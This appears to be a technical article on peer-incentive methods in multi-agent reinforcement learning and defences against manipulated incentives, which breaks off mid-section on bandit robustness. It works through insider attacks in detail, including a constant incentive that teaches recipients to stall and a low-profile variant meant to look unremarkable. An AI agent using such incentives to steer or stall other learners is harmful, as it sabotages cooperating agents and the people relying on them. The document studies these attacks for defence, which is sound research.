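# Defending learning agents against manipulated incentives: exploration floors, budget caps, audits and certified robustness

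## How learning agents reward one another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The designer of the task usually fixes the rewards in advance, but when several programs learn side by side, some designs also let them reward each other. A program learns from these rewards just as it learns from those of the task. Rewards from other learners can lead self-interested learners to cooperate where they otherwise fail to. They also let each learner influence what the others learn, which it can exploit to steer them or stall their learning. Judging defences against such manipulation requires some idea of how these rewards work when no learner is abusing them.

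### Agents, returns and regret

An *agent* is the learning program, and its *environment* is whatever it acts upon. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the problem, the agent follows a *policy*, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action, and its goal is the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The policies that matter here are probabilistic: in each situation they give every action some chance. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ, a number below 1:

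G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

*Policy gradient* methods improve a policy directly. The policy depends on adjustable numbers θ, in practice the weights of a neural network. After an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) the algorithm works out which change in θ would have made each chosen action more probable, and moves θ in that direction in proportion to the return that followed:

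θ ← θ + β · Σ_t G_t · ∇ log π(a_t | o_t)

Here β is the learning rate and π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), actions that led to high returns become more likely and those that led to low returns become less likely. The formula has no term for the source of a reward.

A *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines, is the same problem with almost everything removed. In each round the learner picks one of several arms and sees the reward of that arm only, and its choice has no effect on the arms themselves. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) gives the usual yardstick, *regret*, as the gap between what the learner earned over n rounds and what it would have earned by always pulling the single best arm, picked in hindsight:

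R_n = max_i Σ_t X_{t,i} − Σ_t X_{t,I_t}

where X_{t,i} is the reward of arm i in round t and I_t is the arm the learner chose. A learner whose regret grows in proportion to n is not learning. Good algorithms hold it to the order of √n, or even log n. Because the setting is so bare, it is the easiest place to ask what tampered rewards do to a learner.

### Why self-interested learners get stuck

With more than one agent, the best action for each depends on what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Nothing guarantees that an equilibrium is good for anybody. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard illustration, and the incentive experiments use it with these payoffs to the row player:

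| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so both defect and get −2 each, though both could have had −1. A game is a *social dilemma* if agents that each pursue their own reward leave the group worse off than it needs to be. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) give the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. An agent may defect out of greed, because T > R, or out of fear, because P > S. Agents that learn independently in such games tend to drift into mutual defection.

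One remedy is to let the agents change each other's rewards. An *incentive* is a reward that one agent, the *sender*, gives to another, the *recipient*, which learns from it. The *environment reward* comes from the task itself. The sender delivers incentives through an *incentive channel*, which may simply be a number added to the recipient's reward at each step.

In the simplest design, giving reward to another agent is one of the actions an agent can choose. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied a version in which the giver loses exactly what the others gain. They proved that in a single-round game an agent always does better to keep its gift, so at equilibrium nobody gives. Gifts matter only during training, when they make it less risky for a partner to try cooperating. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning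 to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, pointed out that a sender using ordinary reinforcement learning may never discover that its gifts worked. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, but a gift benefits the sender only after the recipient has learned from it, which may take many episodes.

### Learning to Incentivize Others

In a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent has two parts, which it trains separately. The policy chooses the agent's actions. The incentive function, a second neural network with its own parameters η, takes the agent's observation and the actions all the other agents have just chosen, and outputs one reward for each of those agents.

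Training runs in a cycle. The agents play an episode, and at every step recipient j collects

r^j = r^{j,env} + Σ_{i≠j} r^j_{η^i}

that is, its environment reward plus the incentives from every other agent. It then makes the policy-gradient update given above, using this total as its reward. Call its new parameters θ̂^j. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies, and now the senders learn. Sender i changes η^i so as to increase

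(its own environment return in the second episode) − α · (the discounted sum of the incentives it gave in the first)

The second term, weighted by α, penalizes the sender for giving rewards. Differentiating the first term requires the chain rule. A small change in η^i would have altered the recipient's update, and therefore θ̂^j. A change in θ̂^j alters how the recipient behaves in the second episode, and therefore the sender's return. LIO multiplies the sensitivity of θ̂^j to η^i by the sensitivity of the sender's return to θ̂^j, then sums these products over all recipients. The sender thus learns what rewards to give by differentiating through each recipient's learning step.

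That calculation assumes the sender has access to the recipient's parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues built a decentralised version in which each agent fits a model of the others' policies from their observed behaviour. This version solved the same games but more slowly.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the mechanism in miniature, since there one can write the updates out exactly. Let agent 1 pay agent 2 an amount η_C for cooperating and η_D for defecting. Agent 2's probability of cooperating then changes, at each update, in proportion to

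η_C − η_D − 1

The 1 is the advantage of defection from the table. Without incentives the expression is −1 and cooperation dies out. Agent 1 gains 2 whenever agent 2 cooperates, whatever agent 1 does itself (−1 instead of −3, or 0 instead of −2). Its update therefore raises η_C and lowers η_D until the difference exceeds 1, and from then on agent 2 learns to cooperate. By symmetry, agent 1 also learns to cooperate. Yang and colleagues used this to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. The proof assumes a game without memory and exact gradients, and its incentive update omits the charge for giving incentives. It also shows that only the difference between η_C and η_D affects the recipient's learning, which matters for manipulation. An amount that the sender gives regardless of the recipient's action cancels out of the expected update.

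The penalty for giving incentives, set by α, is hard to tune in practice. Yang and colleagues found that a large α drives the incentives to zero before either agent has had time to learn their effects, while an α of zero lets the sender give incentives that achieve nothing useful.

### The Escape Room

Most of the work on manipulated incentives uses the same test game, ER(N,M), which Yang and colleagues devised for LIO. The game has N agents, a threshold M smaller than N, and three positions: a start, a lever and a door. At each step, every agent stays where it is or moves to another position, and all agents disclose their choices before any incentives are given. An agent that moves gets −1 if fewer than M agents are at the lever or on their way to it. When at least M agents pull the lever, the door opens, and any agent that moves to the door or is already there gets +10. An agent that goes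 to pull the lever gets −1 even if the door opens. An agent that stays put gets 0 unless it is at the door when it opens. The episode ends as soon as an agent gets out, or after 5 steps.

In ER(2,1) the best joint result is therefore 10 − 1 = 9, and in ER(3,2), with two agents at the lever, it is 8. An agent that pulls the lever loses a point and gains nothing, so each agent does better standing at the door while another pulls. If nobody pulls, any movement loses points. A reward of slightly more than 1 is enough to make pulling the lever worthwhile, and the agent at the door can give that much and still keep most of its 10.

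In 20 independent runs of each version, LIO pairs came close to the optimum of 9 and LIO trios came close to 8. Agents trained with plain policy gradients, each on its own reward, never found the cooperative solution. They stayed at the start or went straight for the door, and their joint return was negative. Adding an action for rewarding other agents helped these plain learners in some runs and failed in others, as one would expect if the feedback on giving a reward arrives too late. LIO also came near the best possible joint score in Cleanup, a larger game in which apples grow only while somebody clears waste from a river. One agent settled into cleaning, and the other picked the apples and rewarded it for cleaning.

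In a variant of the Escape Room, only one agent can use the door, and the other, an ordinary policy-gradient learner, can only pull the lever or stay put. With a LIO agent as the sender, the pair again reached a joint return near 9, but the agent at the lever ended up with a negative average reward, even with incentives included. Early incentives had tilted its policy towards the lever. Its exploration then faded, and it kept pulling even when the incentives no longer offset the penalty for doing so. The sender was not designed to cheat, but it maximised its own return minus the amount deducted for giving incentives, and under-rewarding a partner that has stopped exploring helps it do so.

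Incentives for the wrong actions can also change an agent's behaviour. Yang and colleagues give the example of a Cleanup run in which an agent that had been cleaning reliably stopped for a while, around the 30,000th episode, when it received such incentives.

Altmann and colleagues later used LIO as a baseline and changed the scale of the environment rewards during training while keeping the greed and fear inequalities intact. LIO withstood every change in a four-player coin-collecting game, but its cooperation deteriorated markedly in the other games. They attribute this to LIO learning the size of its incentives relative to one particular reward scale. The weakness appears even when nobody manipulates the incentives, but it also matters for defence. An incentive of 2 outweighs a penalty of 1 but not a penalty of 10, so setting a fixed limit on incentives requires knowing the scale of the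 task's rewards.

### Limits that only an honest sender keeps

The last layer of LIO's incentive network limits incentives by squeezing each output into the range from 0 to a constant, R_max. Yang and colleagues set R_max to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 2 in the Escape Room and Cleanup, so that incentives could outweigh any penalty or missed opportunity that cooperation entails. An honest partner in the Escape Room can thus send any one recipient at most 2 per step, or 10 over a 5-step episode.

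The limit is part of the sender's own network, however, and the recipient adds up whatever arrives. A sender that replaces its last layer or bypasses the network can therefore transmit a number of any size, including a negative one. A dishonest sender can also remove LIO's penalty for giving by setting α to zero. It loses nothing by doing so, because the penalty appears only in the objective that trains the incentive function, not in the reward that trains the sender's policy. In gifting, by contrast, the giver's reward falls by the amount of the gift.

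Recipients have no counterpart to either restraint. Yang and colleagues state that LIO assumes recipients cannot reject an incentive, and suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some of what others offer. A recipient's only precaution is to keep trying every action with some small probability during training, which is meant to let the agents discover what the incentives reward. Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *PIMbot*, a study of robots that manipulate each other through LIO, that recipients run no sanity check on incoming incentives. They built an attack on this weakness that sends a constant incentive far larger than any reward in the game.

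Other peer-reward methods also assume good faith. In DRIVE, which Altmann and colleagues propose in place of LIO, agents report their rewards to each other and shift their own rewards by the differences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of exploiter and exploited, so defection is no longer advantageous, and the swap still occurs if all rewards are rescaled in the same way. The method works if the reports are true, but an agent that misreports a difference can impose an unjustified penalty on an honest neighbour, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

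### Misuse and the threat model

Yang and colleagues wrote in the broader impact statement of their 2020 paper that how to prevent an agent from "misusing the incentive function to exploit others" remained an open question, and they pointed to research on reward tampering as a possible source of answers. The Cooperative AI Foundation now warns in its call for research proposals, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, that peer incentives are potentially dual-use. The foundation seeks methods that scale to agents built on large language models and that hold up when some participants do not adopt them.

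A *fake incentive* is one that a sender transmits to distort the recipient's learning rather than to reward useful behaviour. From the recipient's side, it looks like a case of *reward poisoning*, an attack that alters the rewards a learner observes so that it learns what the attacker wants. Results on poisoned bandits and single agents are therefore relevant, but they don't carry over exactly. In ordinary poisoning there is a true reward, and any alteration of it is damage. The incentive channel, however, exists to alter rewards, and an honest incentive should change what the recipient does. Regret also becomes ambiguous. When agents succeed in Escape Room, the one that pulls the lever has positive regret on environment reward alone, because it receives −1 when it could have stayed at the start for 0. A defence that eliminated this regret would also prevent the cooperation.

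A *threat model* specifies an attacker's abilities, knowledge and goal. For the incentive channel, the attacker is an insider, an agent in the group with the same right to send incentives as the others. It controls its own actions and the size and timing of the incentives it sends. It can also ignore the incentives it receives and learn from its environment reward alone, as one attacker studied by Nikkhoo and colleagues does. This requires an agent to be able to tell the two kinds of reward apart, and several defences require the same ability in the recipient. The attacker cannot tamper with the environment reward, the incentives that others send, or the recipient's learning rule.

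The attacker's knowledge varies more. Any LIO sender observes the others' chosen actions before it sends rewards, so it can reward one action and not another. In the idealised version it also has the recipients' parameters and gradients, and could in principle compute the reward that moves their policies furthest in the direction it prefers. At the other extreme, a sender that gives the same large reward at every step needs to know only roughly how large the game's own rewards are.

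*PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which extends the 2023 study, builds two aims into the attacker's objective. One is private gain, measured as the attacker's return minus the average return of the others, less a cost for giving incentives. The other is the welfare of the whole team, which the attacker can try to lower or raise. The attacker's aim affects what a defence can rely on. An attacker seeking private gain in the Escape Room still needs somebody to open the door, and it has reason to limit the incentives it gives if giving them has a cost. An attacker that aims to make the team fail doesn't need the door opened, and a cost for giving deters it only if its budget can run out. *PIMbot* does give the attacker a budget and stops its incentives for the rest of the episode once it overspends, but the attacker imposes this limit on itself, as it does with R_max.

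## What manipulated incentives do to a learner

Most of the direct evidence on fake incentives comes from the two PIMbot studies. In the first, Nikkhoo and colleagues placed one dishonest agent among LIO learners and kept LIO's hyperparameters. They ran each setting ten times, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in three versions of the Escape Room that they built for simulated wheeled robots. Two of their attacks work through the incentive channel, and two others use only the attacker's own moves.

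### A constant incentive of 50

The simplest attack sends each of the other agents an incentive of 50 at every step, whatever that agent does. Nikkhoo and colleagues chose 50 because it exceeds the largest reward in the Escape Room, 10. The agents explored and sometimes got out for about 1,800 episodes, and then their success rate fell to nearly zero.

The early successes are weak evidence of learning. An untrained agent picks among the three positions roughly at random. In ER(2,1), two such agents have a 2/9 chance at each step that one goes to the lever and the other to the door, so they get out by luck in about 72% of episodes. Yang and colleagues had LIO agents in this game make a share ε of their choices uniformly at random, and lowered ε from 0.5 to 0.1 over the first 1,000 episodes. After that, each action still has a probability of at least 1/30. If both agents otherwise stand still,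 these random moves get somebody out in about 1% of episodes. If the agents learned early on to stay put, one would therefore expect moderate success followed by almost none.

### Ignoring incentives while still sending them

In the second attack, which Nikkhoo and colleagues call partial communication, the dishonest agent ignores incoming incentives but still sends its own as in standard LIO. The dishonest agent consistently earned more than the honest agents. The team also learned faster, reaching the best joint return after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 in ER(2,1), and after 10,500 instead of 14,000 in ER(4,2).

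Li and colleagues attribute the speed-up to stability. Two ordinary LIO agents keep adjusting to each other's changing incentives, whereas an agent that ignores incentives gives the others something fixed to adapt to. They say the effect held across ten random seeds in games with enough spare agents. But ER(2,1) has no spare agent, and the speed-up was larger there. A simpler explanation may be that the attack settles which agent does what. No incentive can get the dishonest agent to pull the lever, so it can only take the role at the door, and the two agents no longer have to work out which of them pulls. No experiment has tested either explanation.

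In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the attacker gains at its partner's expense. Nikkhoo and colleagues found that the attacker reached its maximum reward but the pair did not reach the best joint result. Yang and colleagues had earlier found much the same when they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that could receive incentives but not send them. The ordinary learner cooperated while the LIO agent defected, and their joint reward settled near −3 instead of −2. Whether this attack hurts the group therefore depends on the game. In the Escape Room, it would look like an improvement to anyone watching only the team's score.

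### Attacks that combine incentives with bad actions

An agent can also make a team fail without tampering with the incentive channel. When the attacker simply stood still, success in ER(2,1) and ER(4,3) dropped to zero because these games need every agent. ER(4,3), for example, needs three at the lever and one at the door. The honest agents still solved ER(4,2), which needs only three of its four agents. The results were the same when the attacker learned to minimise its own reward. These runs call for some caution because Nikkhoo and colleagues describe the honest agents as sending negative incentives to the idle one. LIO's published network cannot produce negative incentives, so their implementation probably differs from the original.

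The 2026 study combines the two kinds of attack. At each update, the attacker computes one gradient for its private gain and another for the team's welfare. It then looks for a step that serves both goals by choosing the weights that make the gradients' weighted sum as short as possible, with a minimum weight on each. Against LIO, this raised the attacker's reward above its peers' in the Escape Room but had almost no effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

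Li and colleagues also applied the combined attack to a different method, agents called Reciprocators, which learn something like tit-for-tat. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) introduced them in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance for each other agent. The balance rises when the other agent's actions increase the Reciprocator's expected return, and it falls as the Reciprocator repays the favour. The Reciprocator gives itself an extra reward for helping agents with a positive balance and for hurting agents with a negative one. Agents influence each other only through ordinary moves in the game, without sending rewards, and Zhou and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods such as LIO.

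| Game | Reciprocators' success rate | With the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| ER(4,3) | 80–90% | near zero |
| ER(4,2) | 80–90% | below 30% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | nearly 90% | below 10% |
| Stag Hunt | 80–90% | near zero |

In Stag Hunt, each agent earns 5 if all of them hunt the stag, and an agent that hunts a hare earns 1 whatever the others do.

These drops are large, but they are weak evidence about incentives, because the attack mixes false incentives with bad actions and Li and colleagues report only the combined version against Reciprocators. In ER(4,3) and Stag Hunt, the bad actions could explain the drops, since one agent can prevent success by refusing to take part. The ER(4,2) result is harder to explain this way, because LIO teams coped there with an idle or self-defeating member. The false incentives may have caused it, or the attacker's actions may have provoked the Reciprocators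 into retaliating, at the team's expense. Only a run with incentives alone could separate these explanations, so the evidence that the incentive channel is itself a weakness comes mainly from the constant of 50.

### Does the gradient vanish?

According to both PIMbot papers, that constant works because 50 is much larger than every other reward, so the recipient's total is about 50 whatever it does. The gradient is then roughly zero, and the policy stops changing. If this explanation were right, a learner would be safe as long as something else kept it exploring.

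The policy-gradient formula does not bear this out. An unconditional payment cancels out of the expected update not only in the Prisoner's Dilemma but in any game whose episodes last a fixed number of steps, T. A constant incentive c adds the following amount to the return from step t:

C_t = c · (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−t))

This depends on the step number and on nothing the agent does. Its contribution to the expected update is therefore a sum of terms of the form C_t · E[∇ log π(a | o)], and each of these is zero:

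E[∇ log π(a | o)] = Σ_a π(a | o) · ∇π(a | o) / π(a | o) = ∇ Σ_a π(a | o) = ∇1 = 0

Adding the same constant to every action's reward does not change the expected update, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. This requires that the learner differentiate the same probabilities it samples from, including any forced exploration. Rounding the total reward to 50 removes the differences between actions, which are all that the expected gradient depends on.

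But a learner updates from samples, and the constant makes those updates far noisier. Suppose a one-step game gives a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and the policy picks each half the time. Let θ be the log-odds of A, and leave out the learning rate. Without incentives, θ changes by 0.5 after A and by 0 after B, an average of 0.25. With 50 added to both rewards, θ changes by +25.5 after A and −25 after B. The average is still 0.25, but a typical sample now differs from it by about 25 instead of 0.25, which is about a hundred times as much noise for the same signal.

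The direction of the noise matters too, because adding a large positive constant to every reward makes each action the agent tries more probable simply because the agent tried it. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) called this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. They studied it by changing the baseline, a number the learner subtracts from its returns before updating. Lowering the baseline has the same effect as adding that amount to every reward. In a bandit with two arms paying 1 and 0, they set the baseline to −1 and ran natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly it changes the policy. Of 100 runs at each of three learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse arm, with the 22% at the highest rate. They proved that with any fixed negative baseline, this learner has some chance of choosing the worse arm forever.

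Chung and colleagues separated this effect from noise by comparing two baselines that give updates of equal variance, one above the minimum-variance value and one below it. On a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, while some runs with the lower baseline got stuck on the second-best arm. They proved a more favourable convergence result for plain policy gradient, which LIO uses in the Escape Room. A constant incentive might therefore delay a LIO recipient for a long time without trapping it permanently.

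### Success stops the payments

The cancellation above needs episodes of fixed length. In the Escape Room, the incentives stop as soon as somebody gets out. The recipient's actions therefore affect how many payments of 50 it collects:

| What the recipient does | Its return without incentives | With 50 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for all five steps | 0 | 250 |
| Leaves by the door at the first step | 10 | 60 |
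| Pulls the lever so that another agent leaves at the first step | −1 | 49 |

LIO's discount factor of 0.99 lowers the 250 to about 245, which doesn't change the result. Getting out is now a loss of 190. The gradient is clearly nonzero and points towards stalling, so a recipient that stalls has learned correctly from the rewards it received. It could earn even more, 260, by waiting four steps and leaving on the fifth, but this is hard to time because the agents' observations contain no step counter.

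The attack can work this way with a constant far below 50. With a constant c per step, stalling yields 5c and leaving at once yields c + 10, so stalling wins once c exceeds 2.5. The threshold is lower at the lever. Suppose an honest agent offers an incentive of 2 for a pull that lets somebody out immediately. The pull then yields c − 1 + 2 = c + 1, and stalling beats it once c exceeds 0.25. Since an honest agent may send up to 2 per step, a constant of this size would look unremarkable.

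The PIMbot experiments cannot show how much of the collapse comes from noise and how much from termination, because either would make success disappear. The Prisoner's Dilemma would separate the two causes, since its episodes always last five rounds, but Nikkhoo and colleagues report the constant incentive only for the Escape Room. The Escape Room could also separate them if it were changed to keep delivering all five steps' incentives even after an agent has left. If the agents then learned to escape, termination would be the main cause.

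### What a baseline would repair

The usual remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a learned baseline, which estimates the return the agent can expect from its present situation. In the one-step game with 50 added, the expected reward is 50.5. Subtracting it leaves +0.5 after A and −0.5 after B, so both samples move θ by +0.25, which removes the noise. Such a baseline also counters committal behaviour. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), it is enough to guarantee that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy when rewards are deterministic.

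LIO's learners have a baseline in Cleanup but not in the Escape Room or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yang and colleagues also ran Cleanup with a 50-step limit and no early exit. A constant incentive should do much less damage there, though neither PIMbot study includes the game.

A baseline has to learn the constant before it can remove it, so a sender that keeps changing the amount can keep its estimate out of date. In the Escape Room, the baseline would also need to know how many steps remain, since an agent at the start may have five more payments coming or only one. A baseline also doesn't address termination. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and in the Escape Room that gradient favours stalling, so the recipient would only learn to stall more reliably.

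### What potential-based shaping would repair

An older result deals with the expected gradient itself. Designers often add rewards to a task to guide a learner, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of N steps nearly all the terms cancel, and the discounted total of the added rewards is

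γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The agent's behavior affects only the first term, which depends on where and when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this term can change which policy is best, and that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time, prevents this.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant incentive c to every reward amounts to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). For c = 50 and γ = 0.99, that is −5,000. The PIMbot attacker leaves this potential in place when the episode ends, which is why the recipient loses reward by ending it early. If the final potential were set to zero, the recipient would count the incentive on its last step as 5,000 instead of 50. The incentives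 would then add the same discounted total, 5,000, to every episode regardless of length, so leaving by the door would again be better than standing still.

That restores the right preference, but every episode now ends with an enormous reward, so without a good baseline the noise is worse than before. Müller and Kudenko warn that, early in training, large shaping rewards on the final step can draw an agent towards any ending or drive it away from all of them. A recipient that recognises a constant would do better to subtract it.

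More ambitiously, recipients could use the theory as a filter and count only incentives that have the potential-based form. That would be safe but would defeat the purpose of the channel. Grześ cites proofs that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of multi-agent games, so mutual defection would remain the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. LIO works because its incentives change which outcomes are equilibria.

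Neither remedy helps against a sender that pays for particular actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, paying 50 for either action leaves the recipient's drift towards cooperation at −1, while paying 2 for defection alone lowers it to −3. The smaller payment does more harm in expectation, and no baseline removes its effect, because the learner can't distinguish it from a genuine difference between the actions. A sender can also pay honestly until the recipient has learned the desired behaviour and then stop.

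### The safeguards that the PIMbot papers propose

Nikkhoo and colleagues end the 2023 paper with a few suggestions. Agents could keep exploring to some extent independently of the collaboration protocol, though the researchers doubt that this would help in tasks without an optimal solution. A central unit could manage the robots' policies and the rewards they exchange. Designers could also rework tasks to need fewer robots.

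In the 2026 paper, Li and colleagues again recommend exploration that ignores received incentives, and they add sanity checks on the size of incoming incentives and limits per step and per episode. A central auditor would inspect policies and reward flows, using a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Robots would authenticate and number their messages so that an outsider could not forge an incentive or replay an old one. The system would also track the team's welfare, the variance of incentives and conflicts between gradients, and would fall back on a cooperative baseline if these looked wrong. Li and colleagues list certified defences against fake incentives, which have a proved guarantee, as future work.

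Neither Li and colleagues nor the 2023 study tests any of these defenses, and some have gaps that are visible without testing. Authentication establishes who sent an incentive, but the PIMbot attacker is an insider and can validly sign an incentive of 50. Tracking the team's welfare would miss the agent that ignores incentives in the Escape Room, because the team does better with that agent than without it. Exploration, the first item on both lists, follows from the belief that a large constant freezes the recipient's policy. If the recipient is instead learning that escape leaves it 190 worse off, trying the door more often will give it more evidence for staying where it is.

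## Exploration that ignores incoming incentives

With an exploration floor, an agent tries every action now and then, whatever rewards it has received. The agent works out its learned policy π as usual but acts on a mixture:

π̃(a | o) = (1 − ε) · π(a | o) + ε / |A|

where |A| is the number of actions. With probability ε the agent disregards what it has learned and picks an action at random, so the probability of any action stays at or above ε/|A|. For this to work as a defence, ε must never reach zero, and nothing that a sender transmits may change it. A designer can meet both conditions by fixing ε, or a timetable for lowering it, before training starts.

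The entropy bonus, a common alternative, fails the second condition. It gives many learners, including LIO's, a small reward for spreading their probability over several actions. In the Escape Room, LIO weights this bonus by 0.01, so with three actions it is worth at most 0.011 per step. A sender's payment of 2 for one action easily outweighs it. In a one-step game with no other rewards, the policy that maximizes the payment plus the bonus would choose each other action with a probability of about e^−200.

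### The floor that LIO already has

Both PIMbot papers recommend exploration that doesn't depend on the incentive protocol, which LIO already has. Yang and colleagues lower the exploration parameter ε according to the number of episodes alone. It ends at 0.1 in the two-player Escape Room, 0.3 in the three-player version, 0.05 in Cleanup and 0.01 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They chose the Escape Room and Cleanup values by searching for good learning performance with no attacker present.

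Whether the attacked agents in PIMbot had this floor is less certain. Nikkhoo and colleagues and Li and colleagues both write that they kept LIO's hyperparameters, but they name only θ and η, which are the learned weights of the two networks, and neither paper gives an exploration rate. They most likely kept all of LIO's settings, in which case the agents that collapsed under the constant incentive were still exploring. The results are consistent with either a floor of 0.1 or no floor, because two stalled agents with that floor would escape so rarely that their success rate would look like zero on a plot. If the floor was there, this safeguard failed an unintended test in the constant-incentive experiment.

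### Exploring alone and exploring together

With ε = 0.1 and three actions, an agent tries the lever by chance 3.3% of the time. Two agents do so at the same step about 0.11% of the time, and three about 0.004%. Opening the door also requires somebody to be at it. Suppose that every agent's learned policy keeps it at the start, so that the team escapes only when all the necessary random moves coincide. The average number of episodes between such accidents is then roughly:

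| Game | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ER(2,1) | 90 | 10 |
| ER(3,2) | 1,800 | 67 |
| ER(4,3) | 40,000 | 500 |

LIO teams needed 14,000 episodes to master ER(4,2). A stalled ER(4,3) team with ε = 0.1 would probably never see the door open in that many episodes. The table may also explain why Yang and colleagues chose 0.3 for three agents after their search, since three agents at 0.3 make a chance discovery about as often as two agents at 0.1.

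Raising ε further lowers the agents' reward. Once the agents have settled into their roles, each does its part at a given step with probability 1 − 2ε/3. Four agents all do so 76% of the time with ε = 0.1 but only 41% with ε = 0.3, and when an attempt fails, each agent that moved loses a point.

Honest incentives avoid this problem. A sender can reward an agent for pulling the lever even if nobody else pulls, so each agent can learn its part separately, and the team doesn't have to wait until all pull at once by chance. A defence that makes agents ignore incentives therefore removes their main way of discovering joint action, and an exploration floor is a poor replacement.

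The agents could instead explore at the same time, using a shared random seed to decide when they all pick actions at random. The chance of a joint accident in ER(4,3) then contains one factor of ε rather than four, so with ε = 0.1 an accident happens about every 40 episodes rather than every 40,000. But the attacker is a member of the team and would know the seed too. It could refuse to take part, or send its fake incentives only on the steps when the others are gathering evidence.

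### What exploration reveals

An agent that tries all its actions can discover that a payment is unconditional. With a floor of 1/30 and episodes of five steps, it takes each action at least once every six episodes on average. If a payment of 50 follows every action, a hundred episodes are more than enough to show that the payment doesn't depend on the agent's choice.

The agent can detect this only if it examines the incentives at each step. If it tracks only its total return, further exploration will confirm that stalling yields a higher return than escaping.

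If an attacker pays only for particular behaviour, exploration also confirms to the recipient that the payment depends on that behaviour. For example, if a sender pays only for defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a recipient that keeps trying cooperation becomes more certain that defection earns more. LIO senders see each action before they pay, so they can respond to exploratory actions as reliably as to any others.

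An exploration floor is more useful against a sender that changes its behaviour. In the two-player experiment, the agent at the lever ended up with too little reward because it had stopped exploring and didn't learn that standing still had become the better choice. An agent that keeps trying the alternatives gathers the evidence it needs to leave. Exploration can also help when the sender is honest. Yang and colleagues observe that LIO senders maintain correct incentives if recipients explore enough that they might deviate. When recipients settle completely, the incentive function has no more examples of wrong behaviour to learn from. In one Cleanup run, a sender began to reward its partner for firing the cleaning beam and missing, probably because the partner no longer missed.

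### Gathering evidence without learning from it

Policy-gradient learners make poor use of the evidence from a floor. Take a one-step game in which action A earns 10 and action B earns 0, and suppose past manipulation has pushed the learned probability of A down to 0.001. With ε = 0.1, the agent still tries A about 5% of the time. If p is the learned probability of A and θ its log-odds, the expected update to θ, leaving out the learning rate, is

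(1 − ε) · p · (1 − p) · 10

which comes to about 0.009. At p = 0.5 it would be 2.25, or 250 times as much. Without a floor, the update at p = 0.001 would be 0.01, so the floor has made it slightly smaller. The agent samples A about 50 times as often, but each sample moves θ much less, because most of A's probability now comes from the fixed floor, which θ can't change. The floor does make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't bring a neglected action back any faster on average.

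The calculation assumes that the learner differentiates the mixed probabilities it acts on, which is also the condition under which a constant incentive cancels out of the expected update. A learner that keeps an average of the rewards it has seen for each action does not have this difficulty, because it would learn that A earns 10 after trying it a few dozen times. A floor therefore works best with a learner that keeps such averages.

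### Separate estimates for the task and the incentives

Such a learner can also keep its averages apart. For each action it estimates how much environment reward follows, and separately how much it receives from each sender i:

Q(a) = Q_env(a) + Σ_i Q_i(a)

This split is exact for a fixed policy because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The channel has to label incentives by sender so that the recipient can tell them apart from its environment reward and from other senders' incentives.

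The agent can then check whether a sender's incentives per step are the same for all actions, and subtract them if so. It can also work out how much it gives up by complying with a sender, by subtracting the environment estimate of the action the sender rewards from the highest environment estimate. If a sender stops sending incentives, only that sender's estimate falls, so the agent has less to unlearn than if it had kept a single combined estimate.

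The estimates don't show which incentives are honest. Under the constant incentive of 50, the environment estimates favour leaving by the door, 10 to 0, and the incentives reverse that order. But an honest payment for pulling the lever also has to reverse it.

The agents also can't fall back on the environment estimates alone, because they would then behave like the plain policy-gradient learners in the original Escape Room experiments, which never found the cooperative solution. The PIMbot attacker that ignored incentives did well by learning from environment reward alone, but only because its partners kept responding to its incentives. An attacker can also manipulate the environment estimates indirectly. A fake incentive can't change the reward for standing at an open door, but it can keep the other agents away from the lever, which lowers the actual value of going to the door.

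### How much corruption an attack needs

Bandit theory gives exact results on what forced exploration is worth against tampered rewards. A standard bandit algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having tried it rarely, then pulls the arm with the highest score:

score(i) = average_i + √(8 · log t / N_i)

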